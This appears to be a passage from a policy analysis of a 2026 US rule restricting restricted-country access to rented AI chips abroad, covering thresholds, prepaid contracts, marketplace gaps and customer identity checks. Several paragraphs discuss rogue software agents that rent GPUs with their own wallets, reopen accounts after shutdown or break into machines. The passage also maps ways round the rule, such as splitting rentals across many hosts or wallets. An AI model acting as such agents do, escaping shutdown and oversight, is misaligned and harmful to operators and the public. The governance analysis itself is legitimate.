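| Nvidia GB200 rack of 72 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 racks |

At the illustrative price of 2 dollars per GPU-hour, 758 H100s cost 1,516 dollars an hour, or about 36,000 dollars a day. A prepaid balance of 5,000 dollars would last a little over three hours. The threshold is far above what a hobbyist or a typical software agent could rent, but low for a company developing AI models. The new rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025 and which would have allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

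Dividing 12 million by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion operations a second, whichever chip is used. At that speed, a tenant would need about 154 days to perform 10^25 operations, the training threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The tenant would need more than four years to reach 10^26, the level at which the revoked 2023 order required developers to report to the government. Real training runs take longer because chips rarely work at their peak speed.

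Running a finished model takes far fewer chips. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 16 H100s, so a Chinese company could run 47 copies on 752 chips without passing the threshold.

As worded, the threshold depends on capacity, regardless of how long it is rented. A restricted company that rents 800 H100s for one hour, at a cost of 1,600 dollars, exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 700 for a year, at a cost of more than 12 million dollars, stays below it.

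### Access that a customer has already paid for

The rule does not exempt existing contracts. A data centre that was already providing "significant" computing to restricted companies before 19 November must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) puts the deadline at 17 February 2027 and notes that applying by then isn't enough.

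Suppose a company with headquarters in Shanghai paid 17.52 million dollars in advance for 1,000 H100s in a Malaysian data centre for a year from 1 September 2026, at 2 dollars per GPU-hour. If the operator has no licence on 17 February and stops the service, the customer has used 169 days and loses the remaining 196, worth about 9.4 million dollars. The rule doesn't address refunds, so who bears that loss depends on the contract. The operator might instead cut the customer back to 757 chips, just under the threshold, and refund the difference.

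BIS can't switch off a machine in Malaysia. It can only pressure the operator to stop the service, much as sanctions did with Zservers' suppliers. An operator that keeps serving a restricted customer without a licence will "face future export restrictions", which could cut off its supply of American chips. That threat is serious for a data centre that plans to grow, but weaker for one that already has all the chips it wants.

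The rule restricts transactions, so an operator that merely continues a service might also argue that it has made no new transfer and doesn't need a licence. WilmerHale notes that BIS hasn't identified which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift, and the rule doesn't define "significant", although BIS seems to mean the 12 million threshold.

BIS may also have lacked the authority to issue the rule. It had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power, and then issued the rule without that law. A customer who lost a prepaid service could try to challenge the rule in court on that ground. However, Congress has exempted most export control decisions from ordinary judicial review, and a ruling would probably come long after the prepaid period had ended.

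Some operators may already be liable for past rentals. BIS now maintains that its October 2023 rule always applied when a restricted company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, meaning it used more than half of the computing. It asks companies that broke this rule to report themselves. National Law Review treats this as a retroactive ban, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable. Operators had some reason to think such rentals were lawful, since the 2009 advice had never been publicly replaced. But a host that fears a penalty for the past three years may still end a contract before February.

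In the formula for running time, the detection time D is close to zero for a large customer the operator already knows, and the delay A is at most 90 days if the operator obeys. A restricted customer who arrives after 19 November gets no grace period. The operator needs a licence before the customer passes the threshold, so a service that breaks the rule should never start.

### Whom the rule misses

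The rule was written to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on rented American chips, and many tenants who could do harm fall outside it.

| Tenant and machines | Does § 744.24 require a licence? |
|---|---|
| Chinese company, 1,000 H100s in Malaysia | Yes |
| Chinese company, 1,000 H100s in Virginia | No, because the chips haven't left the United States |
| Chinese company, 700 H100s in Malaysia | No, but BIS's reading of the 2023 rule applies if this is over half of the data centre |
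| Indian company, 1,000 H100s in Malaysia for its own models | No |
| Indian company, 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to train a model for a Chinese company | Yes |
| Chinese company, any number of servers without controlled chips | No |
| Software agent on one rented GPU | No |

The rule's most surprising gap is for data centres in the United States. The 2024 proposal would have covered American cloud companies, and the Remote Access Security Act could have covered chips anywhere. Neither is in force, so a Chinese company can rent more computing in Virginia than in Malaysia before this kind of licence requirement applies. Other American laws, including sanctions and the controls on military uses, still apply in both places.

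Location also matters less to a customer from a country that isn't on the restricted list. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data centres to check whether their customers are owned or controlled from the listed countries. A criminal group run from an unlisted country could pass these checks, because they cover ownership and control, not conduct.

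The rule is particularly ill-suited to software agents. One H100 provides about 0.13% of the threshold, and Conway's servers have no GPU. The rule also depends on where a company is headquartered, and a program that pays from its own wallet may have no company behind it. If a restricted company set up the program, BIS could treat the computing as provided for that company, but the data centre operator would have to find out that the company was involved.

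BIS can also notify a company by letter that it needs a licence to send particular items to a particular person or place. These letters could cover arrangements that the general rule misses, and they can take effect immediately. They must still concern a risk that the items will end up in the restricted use, so BIS couldn't easily use one against a small tenant merely because its program was attacking other computers. An official who wanted to stop such a tenant would do better to ask the seller. AWS, for example, can close an account immediately at a government's request.

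### A marketplace of many small hosts

The rule is written for data centres whose operators choose their customers. On Vast.ai or Akash, a tenant may rent from dozens of independent hosts, each of which may own only one or two machines. A host with eight H100s provides about 1% of the threshold, so it would take 95 such hosts to pass it.

Whether to add the hosts together depends on whether they are "linked data centers", meaning facilities connected by physical or digital networks that let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". Vast.ai's hosts share a search page and a billing system, but their machines normally don't work together. A host in Poland has no connection to one in Brazil until a tenant rents from both and runs a program that connects them.

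It isn't clear whether the definition covers a link that only the tenant has created. It includes digital links, and a ban on renting 1,000 GPUs in one building would achieve little if the same customer could connect 125 smaller hosts. But it describes facilities that operate together, and it would be strange if a host broke the law because of software that it couldn't see. BIS would probably need to settle this by amending the rule or publishing guidance. Distance limits the danger, because training a large model requires very fast connections between chips and ordinary internet links between hosts are much slower, but running many separate copies of a finished model doesn't require fast connections.

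The rule is also unclear on whether an operator must add up the computing it provides to separate restricted customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Suppose 100 Chinese companies each rent one eight-GPU H100 machine on a marketplace, each from a different host outside the United States. Together they use 800 GPUs, or about 12.7 million TPP. This total passes the threshold only if the hosts count as linked and the tenants' use is added together. If one Chinese company rents all 100 machines, the total passes the threshold only if the hosts count as linked.

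Even if the total counted, no host could calculate it. A Vast.ai host doesn't know who its tenant is or what the tenant rents elsewhere. Vast.ai can add up the machines rented by one account, but its privacy policy doesn't commit it to finding out where a customer's parent company is. The rule's duties also fall on those who possess, sell or transfer the chips, and Vast.ai doesn't own them. But American export law forbids helping someone else break it, so an American marketplace that knew of a prohibited rental would take a legal risk by continuing to process the payments.

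On Akash, anyone could add up one wallet's GPUs from the public ledger, but the ledger doesn't show who owns the wallet or where they are, and a company could use several wallets. No central company could receive BIS's letter on behalf of all the hosts. But recent GPUs seem to be scarce on Akash, so a tenant would be unlikely to assemble 758 H100s.

The rule may affect small hosts more through their suppliers than directly. A seller of H100 servers must now expect to show BIS what it knows about a foreign data centre's customers. A hobbyist who rents out a server through a marketplace has no customer checks to show. The seller could reasonably conclude that a buyer of one server will never provide 12 million TPP, or it could decide that the sale isn't worth the paperwork. If enough sellers refuse such sales, marketplaces will have a commercial reason to verify tenants for their hosts.

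### The case for identity checks

The November rule requires suppliers to check large customers only for links to restricted countries. Some researchers have long argued for broader checks. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the American government require compute sellers to identify their largest customers, keep records and report high-risk ones, as banks do. They argued that controls on rented computing are more precise than controls on chip sales. A government that approves a chip sale can't easily take the chip back, but a provider can limit a customer's usage and suspend access at any time.

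This argument applies equally to prepaid computing, because the seller keeps the machine. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) developed the idea and gives compute providers four roles: securing systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules.

Both proposals focused mainly on the few customers who train the most advanced models. Egan and Heim wanted a threshold that would cover only these customers and that the government would adjust as technology changed. The November rule takes the same approach, requiring much closer checks on customers near 12 million TPP than on everyone else.

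A high threshold does little to help stop a harmful agent, because an agent that rents one GPU is about 750 times too small to reach it. Identifying its operator would require a threshold of perhaps a few hundred dollars, closer to the American and European limits for anonymous prepaid cards, and the check would then also cover students, hobbyists and small businesses.

It would also not speed up the first shutdown, because a seller can lock an account without knowing whose it is. Names are more useful afterwards, when a seller needs to recognise a customer it has already removed, as Runpod's ban on registering again requires, or police need to find an operator who has moved the agent to another company. If a tenant needs two days to open a new account after each shutdown but the seller needs a week to detect it, the agent runs most of the time. If the seller can match the tenant's name at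 registration, it can prevent the second account from opening, at least on its own service.

### Objections and replies

The most fundamental objection to identity checks for cloud customers is privacy. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, is among those that have raised it. The 2024 proposal applied only to foreign customers, but a seller can't tell who is foreign without asking everybody. Sellers would then hold records connecting names, addresses and payments to rented servers, including servers rented by journalists and political dissidents who have good reasons not to be found. Governments could demand these records, and criminals could steal them. Leaked records exposed thousands of Zservers' customers, even though they had chosen an anonymous host.

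Defenders of identity checks can answer part of this objection. The law could limit what sellers keep and for how long, require a court order before officials see it, and exempt small customers. A legal duty would also change little for most customers of ordinary cloud companies, which already know them through their payment cards. People who now rent anonymously would lose most, and a court order would do little to protect a dissident whose own government controls the courts. Any scheme that identifies the operator of a harmful agent on one GPU would also identify that dissident.

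Identity checks take up a larger share of small sales. If verifying an identity document costs a seller 3 dollars, for example, that is nearly a third of the 10 dollars a student spends to rent a GPU for five hours, but a negligible share of the sale to a customer spending 36,000 dollars a day. Ownership checks are much more expensive because they may require legal work and yearly updates, and the November rule requires them mainly for large contracts. The rule also gives chip sellers a reason to verify each other's checks. Large cloud companies already employ people for this work and small hosts don't, so the cost could push customers towards the largest sellers.

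Checks can also send customers from careful sellers to careless ones, which is why the Dutch government wants European rather than national identity rules for hosts. The November rule partly avoids this problem for controlled chips because it applies to them worldwide. A large customer can't escape it by moving from Malaysia to Kazakhstan, though it can still rent in the United States or from a data centre that uses Chinese-designed chips. Small customers have far more choice because they can use any host with an ordinary GPU. Egan and Heim recognised that their scheme would remain effective only if other countries adopted similar rules.

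Identity checks also don't stop people who lie or steal. An operator can present somebody else's documents or set up a company in an unlisted country. This is why BIS requires sellers to look at indirect ownership and mentions restructurings and spin-offs as ways around the rule. An agent that breaks into a machine, like the prototype virus from Toronto and Cambridge, never becomes a customer, so no seller checks its identity.
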